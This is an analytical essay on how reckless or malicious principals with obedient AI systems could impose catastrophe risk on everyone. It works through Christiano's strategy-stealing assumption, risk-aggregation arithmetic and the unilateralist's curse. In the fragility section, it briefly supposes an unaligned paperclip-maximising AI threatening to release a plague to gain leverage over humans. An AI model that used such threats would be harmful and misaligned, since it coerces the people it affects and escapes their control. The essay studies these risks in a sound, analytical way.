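# How the least cautious holders of AI power set the risk of catastrophe for everyone

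## Shares of influence and risks that fall on everyone

A principal is a person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI system acts. The term comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent whose aims or knowledge may differ from its own. Research on AI alignment deals largely with a version of that problem, which is how to build AI systems that do what their principals intend. If that research succeeds and many principals command capable, obedient AI systems, some principals will still take chances, and a few of those chances may threaten people who would never have taken them. The worst case is a catastrophe, meaning a loss that falls on everyone and that nobody can undo, with human extinction as the extreme.

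### What AI adds to a principal's reach

Paul Christiano, who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, gave a narrow definition of alignment in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He calls an AI system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its principal wants. The definition places no conditions on what the principal wants. An aligned system will therefore act cautiously for a cautious principal and help a reckless one take risks, perhaps after warning about the danger.

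The bets can also grow much larger. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists kinds of work in which great skill brings power today: scientific research, business, military and political strategy, engineering, and persuasion. Until now, anyone directing such work has needed other people to do nearly all of it. A government that wants a new weapon needs physicists and engineers, who can refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper. AI systems that do the same work remove much of that check, and their number depends mainly on money and hardware. Christiano told Filan that the cost of getting the same result from an AI system tends to halve in something like a year. He argued that once AI systems can stand in for human researchers, doubling their number starts to resemble doubling the number of people. He pictured a world of 10 billion humans and perhaps 100 billion human-level AI systems.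 He was describing what happens when the systems disobey, but their numbers matter just as much if they obey, because nothing guarantees that they will be shared equally among people.

### The argument from symmetry

A share is the fraction of total resources or influence that a principal holds. Share preservation is the goal that AI should let each principal keep its present share of influence over the future. This goal is conservative because it protects a billionaire's share as well as a pensioner's. It is attractive because nobody has to settle whose values are right before advanced AI arrives, and principals can decide later how to use their influence.

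Shares of influence matter even when everyone is getting richer, because the outcome of a struggle over scarce resources depends on relative power. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* quotes a passage that illustrates this with the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless one considers the possibility of conflict. AI could likewise make every human wealthier while the AI systems, or the people who use them best, pull further ahead.

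In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano gives a reason to think that humans could keep their share of influence. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, split into 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group is as good as the AI at acquiring influence, each should expect the same result as the AI, so the human groups together should end up with about 99% of the influence.

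That argument depends on a condition Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future has an analogue that a similar-sized group of humans can use to capture a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" here means copying. If the unaligned AI makes money in some way, an aligned AI can do the same and pay the money into a human's account. The influence has to be flexible because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run.

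Jessica Taylor proves the theorem behind the argument in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her game, each of n players picks an action, and player i then receives a share s_i, which may also depend on an unknown fact about the world, x. No share is negative, the shares always add up to 1, and the rules treat all players alike. Taylor shows that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected total share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever x is, if it knows its opponents' policy. To do so, the coalition splits into k − 1 teams, each the size of the opposing group, and each team independently draws its actions from the distribution that the opponents use. By symmetry, each team has the same expected share as the opponents, so the opponents' expected share is at most 1/k. Setting k = 100 gives the 99% result.

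The guarantee covers only large majorities, which is not enough for share preservation. Taylor's other theorem describes a game in which any majority can take almost everything. Only players who choose the most popular action get a share, and the majority agrees on an action drawn at random from a very long list, so outsiders would have to guess it. A principal with 1% of the world's resources could lose nearly all of it this way. Christiano likewise notes that a majority can steal strategies from a minority but not the reverse. Taylor adds that copying is harder than in the model, since the best way to gain resources depends on one's situation; a port, for example, is no use to a landlocked country. The majority must therefore copy a method for turning one's own situation into gains, and she left open how anyone would infer that method from a rival's behaviour.

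Christiano claimed only that the assumption was plausible enough to be worth using, and he spent much of his 2019 post on ways it could fail. In the comments, Wei Dai, a persistent critic of his proposals, suggested that it made more sense as a goal, with researchers working to make it true. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for arguments about particular alignment schemes, though he agreed that the research goal needed a better name. Dai also complained that people, himself included, conflated the claim that humans can match an unaligned AI's influence with the much stronger claim that matching its influence would lead to an acceptable future.

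### Fractions of a total that can vanish

Catastrophe shows most clearly that preserving each principal's share of influence does not preserve what that principal can do. Let R be the world's total resources and s_i the share held by principal i. What that principal can do depends on s_i × R, but share preservation concerns only s_i. Suppose that five states hold 20% each and a war destroys nine-tenths of what each of them has. Each still holds 20%, so the loss does not appear in their shares. If the war destroys everything, each share becomes zero divided by zero, and still no state has gained on any other.

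Taylor's model cannot represent one player causing a loss for everyone. The players' shares of influence add up to 1 by definition, so any share that one player loses must go to another.

Christiano treats the total as roughly fixed because he thinks the futures achievable in the very long run depend mostly on facts about distant stars that nobody can influence yet. Settling space sooner would bring in more resources, but present decisions move the timetable by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. He therefore expects today's decisions to matter mainly by changing how much weight different preferences carry, adding in brackets "or by causing extinction". Treating extinction as an aside is reasonable if very few actors could cause it and hardly any would risk it, but it looks much less reasonable if AI gives many actors the means.

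Copying does not close this gap and can widen it. Suppose one firm gains an edge over its rivals by taking a 5% risk of ending everything. If the rivals copy the strategy, shares of influence may return to where they began, but each firm that joins in raises the chance of ending everything.

### Harm, risk and the loss that nobody can undo

One party can impose a risk on others without harming them, because a risk is a chance of damage and a harm is damage that has occurred. If a laboratory keeps a lethal virus behind a faulty seal for a year and by luck none escapes, it has harmed no one, but it has still exposed the neighbouring town to a danger that the town did not choose.

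People can usually deal with harms after they happen. A driver who knocks down a fence pays for it, and the prospect of paying makes other drivers careful. This works only if there is an owner to compensate and a driver who can pay, and extinction would leave neither.

People usually learn how dangerous a thing is largely by watching it go wrong on a small scale and then changing course, which they cannot do when the damage is irreversible. Christiano told Filan that there are not many tries at aligning AI, or at a less visible problem that worries him as much, AI's influence on what people come to want. Nobody outside the system could notice the mistake and start again. Christiano measures such losses by the expected fraction of humanity's potential that they destroy, and he guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse on that measure. That figure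 already allows for the chance of success; he would put the loss from a complete failure near 100%. These losses are permanent, so they accumulate. If each one takes a fifth of whatever is left, three of them leave 51% of the original potential and ten leave 11%.

### Why an actor takes a dangerous step

Suppose a step brings a principal a gain G if all goes well and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe, and let p be the chance of catastrophe. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, or equivalently when p is below G/(G + L). That threshold is one measure of the principal's risk tolerance, the largest chance of catastrophe it will accept for a given gain. A principal that thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad as success is good will accept any chance below 1%, while one that thinks it is only four times as bad will accept any chance below 20%.

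Suppose a research laboratory, a ruler and a doomsday sect are each about to take the same step, and its true chance of causing a catastrophe is 5%.

The laboratory has a threshold of 1% and honestly but mistakenly believes that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%. Its values are cautious, and good evidence of the true figure would stop it. Where evidence is poor and many such laboratories can each act alone, the most optimistic one goes ahead, a pattern that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

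The ruler knows that the chance of catastrophe is 5% and goes ahead because his threshold is 20%, so better evidence would not stop him. He is a reckless principal, meaning that he does not want a catastrophe but accepts a much higher chance of one than others would. He may be rational. A man who expects prison or worse if he loses power has little to lose, which makes L small, and most of the damage would fall on people he does not count. To stop him, others must change what he stands to gain or lose, impose a limit that he cannot remove, or keep the capability out of his hands.

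The sect wants catastrophe for its own sake, so it considers no chance too high. Proof that the step carries a 5% chance might lead it to look for a step that carries 50%. Evidence and side payments are useless or harmful against the sect, which leaves defence and denying it the means to cause a catastrophe.

The motives are harder to tell apart from the outside, because an observer sees only the step and what the principal chooses to say about it. A firm that reports a 0.1% chance of catastrophe may believe the figure, or may have talked itself into it because the gain is so large. A firm that privately considers a 5% chance acceptable also has a strong incentive to report 0.1%.

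### A hundred actors at one per cent

Dangerous totals do not require a ruler or a sect. Suppose that 100 actors each take one step with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that the chances are independent. The world escapes only if all 100 steps turn out well. The probability of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 0.99^100, which is about 0.37. The joint chance of catastrophe is therefore 1 − 0.99^100, about 63%. Looked at singly, each actor has a 99% chance of doing no damage at all. The same formula gives the other cases:

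| Chance each actor runs | 10 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |

To keep the joint chance of catastrophe at 1%, a hundred actors must each keep their own risk near 0.01%, a hundredth of the level that looked prudent. They might exceed that limit by a factor of about 100 if each counts only its own losses. Suppose each actor would lose 99 times as much from a catastrophe as it stands to gain, so that under the threshold formula it accepts any risk below 1%. If the other 99 actors would each lose as much, the total loss is 9,900 times the gain, and the threshold that counts everyone's losses is about 0.01%.

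If one of the hundred actors holds back while the others proceed, the joint chance falls only from 63.4% to 63.0%. An actor that expects the others to proceed can correctly conclude that its own caution would change very little.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all 100 actors run copies of one AI system and the danger lies in a single hidden flaw, either all of them fail or none do, and the joint chance drops back to 1%. Real cases presumably lie somewhere between. Christiano expects AI to compress changes that once took centuries into a few years, including whatever path might lead to a destructive nuclear war. A world that made decisions at that pace would also face the risks of those decisions at that pace, which would raise the total again.

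The actors may also differ in how much risk they accept. If 99 of them accept the careful 0.01% and the last accepts 10%, the joint chance of catastrophe is about 11%, compared with 1% if all 100 were careful. Nearly all of the danger then comes from one actor with 1% of the places, and the total would stay at or above 10% however careful the other 99 became.

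## The view that recklessness is a minor exception

In a 2019 post, Christiano listed "recklessness" as the eighth of eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, but wrote that overall it "isn't a big deal". Some actors may not care whether the world survives, so they can use productive but risky strategies that more cautious actors cannot copy. He thought the same could happen with lesser stakes, for example when an actor strengthens its bargaining position by making a commitment that might sacrifice part of the universe.

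### The eleven failures

Christiano was looking for the problems that would most damage the argument from symmetry. He roughly assessed most of the ways it could fail, and recklessness was among those that worried him least.

| Failure | What goes wrong | His opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI alignment | People can build smart AI systems but cannot align them | The most important failure |
| 2. Value drift over generations | Descendants want different things from their ancestors | The main failure in past centuries, but not a great worry now |
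| 3. Other alignment problems | Institutions pursue ends of their own, such as short-term metrics | Real, but smaller than AI alignment |
| 4. Human fragility | Humans need to stay alive, and an AI with other goals can exploit that | No rating |
| 5. Persuasion as fragility | Someone manipulates the person whose wishes an AI follows | Easier to defend against, if people accept isolation |
| 6. Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies win converts more easily than subtle values | More important than fragility |
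| 7. Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority threatens destruction to get a larger share | No strong view, possibly a big deal |
| 8. Recklessness | Careless actors use strategies that cautious ones cannot | Not a big deal |
| 9. Short-term unity and coordination | Actors with simple, explicit goals form coalitions more easily | Probably not a big problem |
| 10. Simulations | Civilisations may have some of their influence inside simulations | No obvious failure |
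| 11. Other preferences | People spend on the present or have scruples about how they gain resources | Mostly small, though he was not confident |

Recklessness and value-sensitive bargaining both arise because one actor can shrink the total, as Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment under Christiano's post. Taylor's theorem assumes that no actor can do this. Most of the other failures arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others, or because humans want more than long-run influence. Solving AI alignment would therefore leave recklessness and value-sensitive bargaining in place.

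### Accident and intent

Christiano sets recklessness aside because he thinks killing everyone on purpose is much easier than doing it by accident. Presumably this is because someone who is trying can search for a method that works, while an accident would have to kill everyone by chance. Fewer people want to kill everyone than are careless about it, but he does not think the difference is large enough to make recklessness the greater risk. He adds that this depends on technology and could change, and that he "could easily be wrong even today".

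Suppose that 10,000 actors have the means to cause a catastrophe. One of them is a destroyer, who wants a catastrophe and has a 10% chance of bringing it about. Another 100 are reckless, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing one by accident. The destroyer adds 1 × 10% = 0.1 expected catastrophes, and the reckless actors add 100 × 0.1% = 0.1. The two dangers are equal because the destroyer is 100 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as any one reckless actor, but there are 100 times as many reckless actors. Christiano is betting that, in the real world, destroyers' higher chance of causing a catastrophe outweighs their smaller numbers.

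Fairly ordinary changes in technology would move the balance in either direction:

| Change from the starting case | Expected catastrophes from destroyers | Expected catastrophes from reckless actors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Better tools raise a destroyer's chance to 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Safeguards cut a destroyer's chance to 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| A touchier technology raises the chance of accident to 1% | 0.1 | 1 |
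| Ten times as many actors of every sort get the means | 1 | 1 |
| Better defences cut every chance to a tenth | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The world can end only once, so an expected number of 1 catastrophe here corresponds to a chance of nearly two in three. Spreading the means to cause catastrophe more widely multiplies both dangers by ten but leaves them equal, so comparing them would not reveal the increase.

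Safeguards against malice leave recklessness as a larger share of the remaining danger. An AI system that refuses to help design a pathogen hinders a murderer, but it does much less to prevent an accident at a company that makes lawful requests and runs its laboratory badly. Accidents also become more likely when a technology can do great damage without anyone aiming it. A leaking chemical plant poisons one valley, whereas a small mistake with a self-replicating organism or an AI system with goals of its own can cause harm everywhere.

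The first item on the list already covers AI systems with goals of their own. In the comments, Christiano told Wei Dai that he was particularly concerned about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time", and that this failure probably belonged in the post too. He therefore puts much of what an outsider would call recklessness with AI under other headings. This makes his verdict on the eighth item easier to defend, but careless principals are still just as dangerous.

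The risk of an accident also builds up over time more than the risk of deliberate destruction, because a reckless firm that gets lucky carries on, while someone who tries to cause a catastrophe and fails may be dead or in prison. If each of the 100 reckless actors has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident every year, the probability that the world gets through ten years without one is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

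Even if Christiano is right that intent is the larger danger, recklessness could still be a serious one. In the starting case, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18.6%, and stopping every reckless actor would reduce it to 10%. If the chance of an accident were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, an intentional catastrophe would be ten times as likely as an accidental one, but the reckless actors alone would still create a 1% chance of catastrophe.

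Dai noted that Christiano plays down recklessness by pointing to people who try to kill everyone, but does not list those people as a separate failure. Dai wrote that some humans do want to kill everyone, for example to eliminate suffering, and could build AI systems with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and that this was "maybe worth separating" from recklessness and fragility.

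### What recklessness earns

Comparing accidents with attacks also leaves out what happens when a gamble succeeds. A reckless actor who avoids catastrophe ends up richer and can gamble again, whereas a destroyer who fails gains nothing. Suppose that 100 actors start with one unit of resources each. Ten of them adopt a strategy that triples their resources in every round, at a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each, and the other 90 don't grow. If no catastrophe occurs, the ten hold 30 of 120 units (25%) after one round, half of all resources after two, and 75% after three. The chance of a catastrophe during those three rounds is about 14%. Tripling is a generous assumption, but a smaller advantage would produce the same shift more slowly.

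Small holders have the most reason to gamble like this. In the same comment under Christiano's post, Finnveden observed that smaller groups have less incentive to contribute to public goods, and he counts not raising the chance of extinction as one. Smaller groups still benefit as much as anyone when larger groups show restraint.

The threshold formula shows how strong the effect can be if each group cares only about its own share of the future. If p is the chance of extinction, a group with 1% that could raise its share to 1.1% gains on average when 1.1 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, so it will accept any p below about 9%. A group with 50% that could gain the same 0.1 percentage points should refuse any p above 0.2%. Share preservation protects small shares, so it also keeps influence with the groups that have the least reason to be careful.

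Christiano assumed that cautious actors cannot copy a reckless strategy, but they might do so, which would be worse. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025) models rivals for a prize who choose how far to take a dangerous activity, and opens with the example of the American and German atomic bomb projects of 1942. In equilibrium, all the players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines whether a given level is an equilibrium. If AI competition works this way, more than 100 of the 10,000 actors would be reckless, and Christiano's comparison with destroyers would need redoing. Multiplying 0.1% by 10,000 would be a mistake, however, because Polborn also finds that additional players reduce the extent of recklessness.

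### Fragility and threats

Human fragility, like recklessness, favours an actor with less to lose. In Christiano's example, an AI that cares only about making paperclips gains an advantage over humans by threatening to release an engineered plague or to wreck the ecosystems they rely on. The plague would kill people and leave the machines running. But the head of a careless laboratory has no such protection and may die with everyone else.

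The asymmetry can also favour humans, since people can attack the complex infrastructure that machines depend on. A human who wants to keep an aligned AI on course has another weakness, because "do what this person wants" is a simple instruction only while the person is there to ask. Christiano thought that in the extreme people could go into storage and be revived later, though he considered it almost certain that this would never be necessary.

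Value-sensitive bargaining works through threats. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. The 99% can't copy this strategy, because they would be threatening to destroy their own 99% share.

How much the minority can gain from such a threat depends on whether the majority believes it. Let q be the probability that the minority would carry out its threat, as judged by the majority, and suppose that the majority values the future in proportion to its share. Refusing then has an expected value of 0.99 × (1 − q), while an even split gives the majority 0.5, so it should refuse an even split unless q is above about 49%. A smaller demand needs much less credibility. At q = 10%, refusing has an expected value of about 0.89, so the majority would do better to give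 up anything less than about 11% of the future. A threat that the majority considers 90% likely to be a bluff could therefore raise the minority's share from 1% to almost 11%. The majority's best defence is probably a reputation for never giving in, since a minority that expects refusal has little reason to make threats.

A threat works only if its target knows about it, and the gain comes from the target's concession, so a successful threat shows up at once as a change in shares. A reckless strategy can work in complete secrecy because its gain comes from the activity itself, and the danger arises each time the actor goes ahead, whether or not anybody notices. An observer who checked only that every principal still had its original share would detect a successful threat but could miss a laboratory taking reckless risks.

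In practice, one actor may both behave recklessly and threaten catastrophe. An actor that would lose little in a catastrophe can threaten one more believably, and Christiano himself counts dangerous commitments as a form of recklessness.

### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

Christiano closes his post with a reply to the whole list. He writes that a large coalition of humans does not have to match a minority's strategy, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. He makes a similar point about actors without scruples, who could pull ahead "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". This is a better answer to recklessness than the comparison of accident with intent, since it works even if there are many reckless actors. But it works only if the majority notices the danger in time, has the power to act, and agrees on what to stop.

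Reckless actors are difficult to notice in time because the majority has to act before anything goes wrong, and a careless laboratory looks much like a careful one. Suppose inspectors examine the 10,000 actors and catch nine out of ten reckless ones, but also misjudge 5% of the careful ones. They would stop 90 reckless actors and about 495 careful ones, so roughly five in six of those stopped would be careful. The ten reckless actors they missed would still create a 1% chance of catastrophe between them. Better inspection would improve these figures, but the majority would have to pay for it long before knowing whether any particular actor was dangerous.

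The majority may lose its power to stop a reckless minority once the minority has the technology. An actor that can destroy the world can threaten to do so if anyone interferes, so the majority then has to bargain with it. No state that has built nuclear weapons has lost them to force. The majority is strongest before a reckless actor gets the technology, but that is also when it has the least evidence that the actor would misuse it.

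People will agree much more easily to stop a sect that wants everyone dead than a profitable business with a small chance of causing disaster. The actors who run the 0.1% risks may also be the majority. If they hold 60% of the world's resources, the cautious actors with the other 40% cannot stop them. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, made the optimistic case conditional in a comment under Christiano's post. He wrote that if humans have solved alignment, control 99% of resources and are not fighting among themselves, they will probably keep at least 99%, but he was a little confused about how the world would get into that position.

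Christiano is fairly optimistic about coordination. On the ninth failure, he suggests that people who want flexible influence could pool it through lotteries, divide the proceeds of joint ventures equitably, or hold votes that overrule certain uses of resources. He notes that many of these procedures work much better among people who expect to have similar preferences or who trust one another. Dai replied that coordination could be hard, citing the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard, though he was unsure whether it would prove easy or hard. Voluntary procedures seem poorly suited to restraining recklessness, because the actor that most needs to accept a vote also gains most by ignoring it.

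A vote that can overrule dangerous uses of resources already looks much like a shared limit on the chance of catastrophe that an actor may create. Christiano does not describe it that way, and he could consistently refuse to. A majority could ban only attempts to kill everyone, as criminal law punishes attempted murder even when the victim is unhurt. Such a ban depends on intent, so nobody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If destroyers account for nearly all of the danger, as he believes, this ban would address nearly all of it.

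Reckless actors are not trying to kill anyone, so the majority cannot stop them without deciding how much risk is too much. If it stops a well-meaning firm that runs a 0.1% chance of catastrophe but leaves alone another that runs a 0.0001% chance, it has judged the first risk too high and the second acceptable. Even if the majority decided case by case and never wrote down a number, a few decisions would set a limit, and every other firm would try to work out where it lay. Anyone who answers the problem of recklessness by saying that the majority can stop the minority has therefore accepted a shared limit, even if they think destroyers are the greater danger.

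Small holders have good reason to want that limit in writing. A coalition strong enough to defeat anyone unscrupulous can also decide who counts as unscrupulous, and it could use an accusation of recklessness as a pretext for seizing a small holder's resources. Taylor's second theorem shows how much a majority can take when nothing restrains it. If the parties agree on the limit in advance and apply it to the majority's own members, a principal with 1% of the world's resources at least knows what it must do to keep them.

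## The view that honest misjudgement calls for joint restraint

A shared limit on risk would also restrain actors who are neither reckless nor hostile, such as a laboratory that honestly estimates the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 5%. Any one careful actor will seldom be that wrong, but when each of many actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) modelled it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and argued that well-meaning actors should hold back to offset it.

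### The boldest of many estimates

In their model, N actors consider the same step. Its true value to the common good is V*, which may be positive or negative and does not depend on who takes the step. Every actor wants to go ahead if and only if V* is positive, but each sees only an estimate, V* + d, where d is a random error independent of everyone else's. F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x.

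If the step is harmful, V* is negative, and an actor mistakenly takes the step when its error is larger than −V*. Each actor therefore refrains with probability F(−V*). All N actors refrain with probability F(−V*)^N, so the chance that at least one takes the harmful step is 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and that V* = −1. Then F(1) is about 0.84, so a lone actor makes the mistake about 16% of the time. With four actors the chance is almost exactly 50%, and with 20 it is about 97%. The same formula gives the figures for worse steps:

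| True value of the step | 1 actor | 4 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | 49.9% | 96.8% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 8.8% | 36.9% | 90.0% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 12.6% |

In the bottom row, actors seldom mistake a very harmful step for a good one because the harm is large relative to their typical error. If the errors were three times as large, a step with a value of −3 would be as likely to happen as a step with a value of −1 in the table, so 20 actors would take it 97% of the time. Small chances of catastrophe are hard to estimate. The laboratory was wrong by a factor of 50, and everyday experience would not have corrected the error.

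Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, and are accurate on average. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem relies on the same fact to explain why large groups that vote tend to be right. But here the most optimistic actor decides whether the step is taken, and that actor's error tends to grow with the size of the group. With normal errors, the most optimistic of five actors overestimates the step's value by about 1.2 units on average, and the most optimistic of 100 by about 2.5. If every actor's estimate is also too high by half a unit, the chance that five actors take a step with a value of −1 rises from 58% to 84%.

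Good steps cause no such problem, because the world misses out only if all N actors are too pessimistic. If people can undo a harmful step, it does less damage, although they may waste resources undoing it or keep reversing one another's work.

### Auctions and vetoes

Economists knew a version of this problem as the winner's curse. Several firms bid for a drilling right that is worth the same to all of them, and each estimates its value separately. The firm with the highest estimate wins, and it has probably overpaid, because the highest of several honest guesses tends to be too high. The same statistics apply to the unilateralist's curse, although its actors want to serve everyone rather than gain for themselves.

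The reverse problem arises when a good step needs everyone's agreement, because the most pessimistic actor then decides the outcome. Bostrom and his colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed dead. They also mention treaties that every signatory must ratify, and the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, each of which can veto a resolution. Some vetoes protect a country's interests, but others may come from an honest judgement that the resolution would do harm, which is how the United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements.

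Requiring unanimous consent to joint restraint would replace a bias towards dangerous steps with a bias against safety agreements. Suppose that a treaty limiting dangerous research would be worth +1 to the world, that all 20 capable states must sign it, and that each state judges its value with the same errors as before. By symmetry, there is a 97% chance that at least one state mistakenly refuses.

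### Rabbits, a magazine and a virus

The clearest historical example in the 2016 paper is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have brought some in. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England. He reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide a touch of home and some hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The case fits the model imperfectly, since Austin seems to have been thinking at least partly of his own pleasure.

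The nuclear examples are less clear-cut. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving policy to a security elite. They pieced together the mechanism and published it in 1979, accepting that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the weapon. Forty years earlier, the physicist Joseph Rotblat had realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped start Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his colleagues say it is perhaps too soon to judge either decision.

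In a later case from 2016, David Evans's team at the University of Alberta assembled horsepox, a virus that does not make people ill, from DNA fragments ordered by mail. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work. KPBS (2018) reported that the pharmaceutical executive Seth Lederman wanted horsepox because it might lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. But Lentzos (2018) pointed out in *How do we control dangerous biological research?* that the same method could produce the smallpox virus. Two leading journals rejected the write-up before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018.

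Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether making horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Lentzos quotes his illustration, in which 100 scientists each decide in good faith whether making horsepox would benefit humanity. It gets made unless all 100 decide against it. Lentzos puts the blame on American policy for dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends. Horsepox was not on the list of agents that required review, and the policy did not cover privately funded work or call for collective decisions.

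Publication followed the same pattern. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, noted that several journals might reject a dangerous paper, but only one has to accept it for it to be published. The horsepox paper's two rejections may have had nothing to do with safety. He also reported that Evans sat on the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research, but that the committee did not hear about the work until it was complete.

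An earlier discussion might have changed the decision. According to Inglesby, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said it would have shared its own horsepox strain, which would have made the synthesis unnecessary. According to Lentzos, however, the CDC would not let the team use its samples commercially. Someone needed to settle the question before the experiment started, but no procedure ensured that anyone would.

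Researchers still disagree about whether the horsepox work did more harm than good. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found a weak scientific case for the vaccine and an even weaker business case. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, judged that publication did not greatly change the likelihood that smallpox would return. He was not neutral, since he had been the academic editor of the horsepox paper, as Coyne (2018) noted in *Horsepox*. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, accepted that their method could be used to build smallpox, but argued that synthetic biology undermines any policy that relies on locking up samples of dangerous viruses. Qualified people disagreed despite having the same facts, which is the situation the model describes, though the company's commercial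 interest is harder to fit into it.

### Three ways to hold back

Bostrom and his colleagues propose that actors who care about the common good should become less likely to act alone in taking or blocking a step for everyone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse on average. They call this the principle of conformity and suggest three ways to follow it.

The first remedy is to share evidence and reasoning. In the model this works very well, because averaging five actors' estimates cancels out most of their errors. In practice, the actors may not know who the others are, and talking takes time. The information itself may also be dangerous. For example, scientists who accidentally made an airborne form of HIV would not be able to consult widely about whether to reveal it. People may also still disagree after reading the same briefing and arguing for days.

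The second way needs no communication. A careful bidder for a drilling right avoids the winner's curse by asking what the right is worth if its own estimate is the highest, and then bidding less. An actor can likewise ask what a step is worth if everyone else has decided against it. Its decision matters only in that case, because otherwise somebody else takes the step anyway.

Bostrom and his colleagues calculate how cautious such an actor should be. They assume that the true values of possible steps are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that the errors are as before, and that everyone acts only on estimates above a common threshold T. The chance that somebody takes a step with value V* is then 1 − F(T − V*)^N, and the best T maximizes expected value over all possible steps. A lone actor should use T = 0, acting whenever its estimate is positive. The best threshold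 rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. At T = 1, the chance that at least one of four actors takes a step with value −1 is about 9%, compared with 50% at T = 0.

The actors need to estimate roughly how many others could take the step and how large everyone's errors are. Bostrom and his colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations reliably, especially when they cannot express the value of a step as a single number.

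The third way is to defer to the group in action without changing one's mind. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule works well. If the group agrees that only its tallest member may decide, the number of actors no longer matters, and the chance of a mistake falls to that of one person. A vote among everyone capable of taking the step works much better, because it goes wrong only if most voters do. The table applies the formula to five actors, with a harmful step worth −1 and a good step worth +1.

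| How the five actors decide | Harmful step happens | Good step happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Each acts only above the best common threshold (about 1.1) | 8% | 95% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Voting prevents most of the mistakes and leads to few missed opportunities, but this advantage depends on the voters making separate errors. If all five rely on the same flawed study, they will make the same errors and approve the harmful step 16% of the time, as one actor would.

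Actors can also defer to an institution that already exists. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information. When no suitable institution exists, actors can pause while they create one. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, so that they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. National laws are a limited remedy for AI, because even if every scientist obeys the law of their own country, the country that judges a step most favourably is the most likely to allow it, and the curse reappears among states.

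If no vote is possible, an actor can imagine one and go ahead only if it believes most of the others would agree. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so imagining a vote would probably reduce the curse without removing it.

Bostrom and his colleagues leave open who should vote. If three actors could take a step and two favour it, a vote among the three would approve it even if millions of people who would suffer the consequences object. Limiting the vote to capable actors also leaves out those who judged the step a bad idea and never acquired the means, which tilts the result towards going ahead. But if everyone votes, outsiders may lack the information needed to judge. Bostrom and his colleagues also consider a nation that wants to vote on a geoengineering project but intends to proceed whatever the result. They suggest that the others may be right to exclude it.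 Excluding that nation is fair but would not stop the project.

### Actors who already allow for the curse

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the formula but disputes how widely it applies. It uses a 1998 result by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer to show that rational, well-meaning actors would not simply follow their own judgement.

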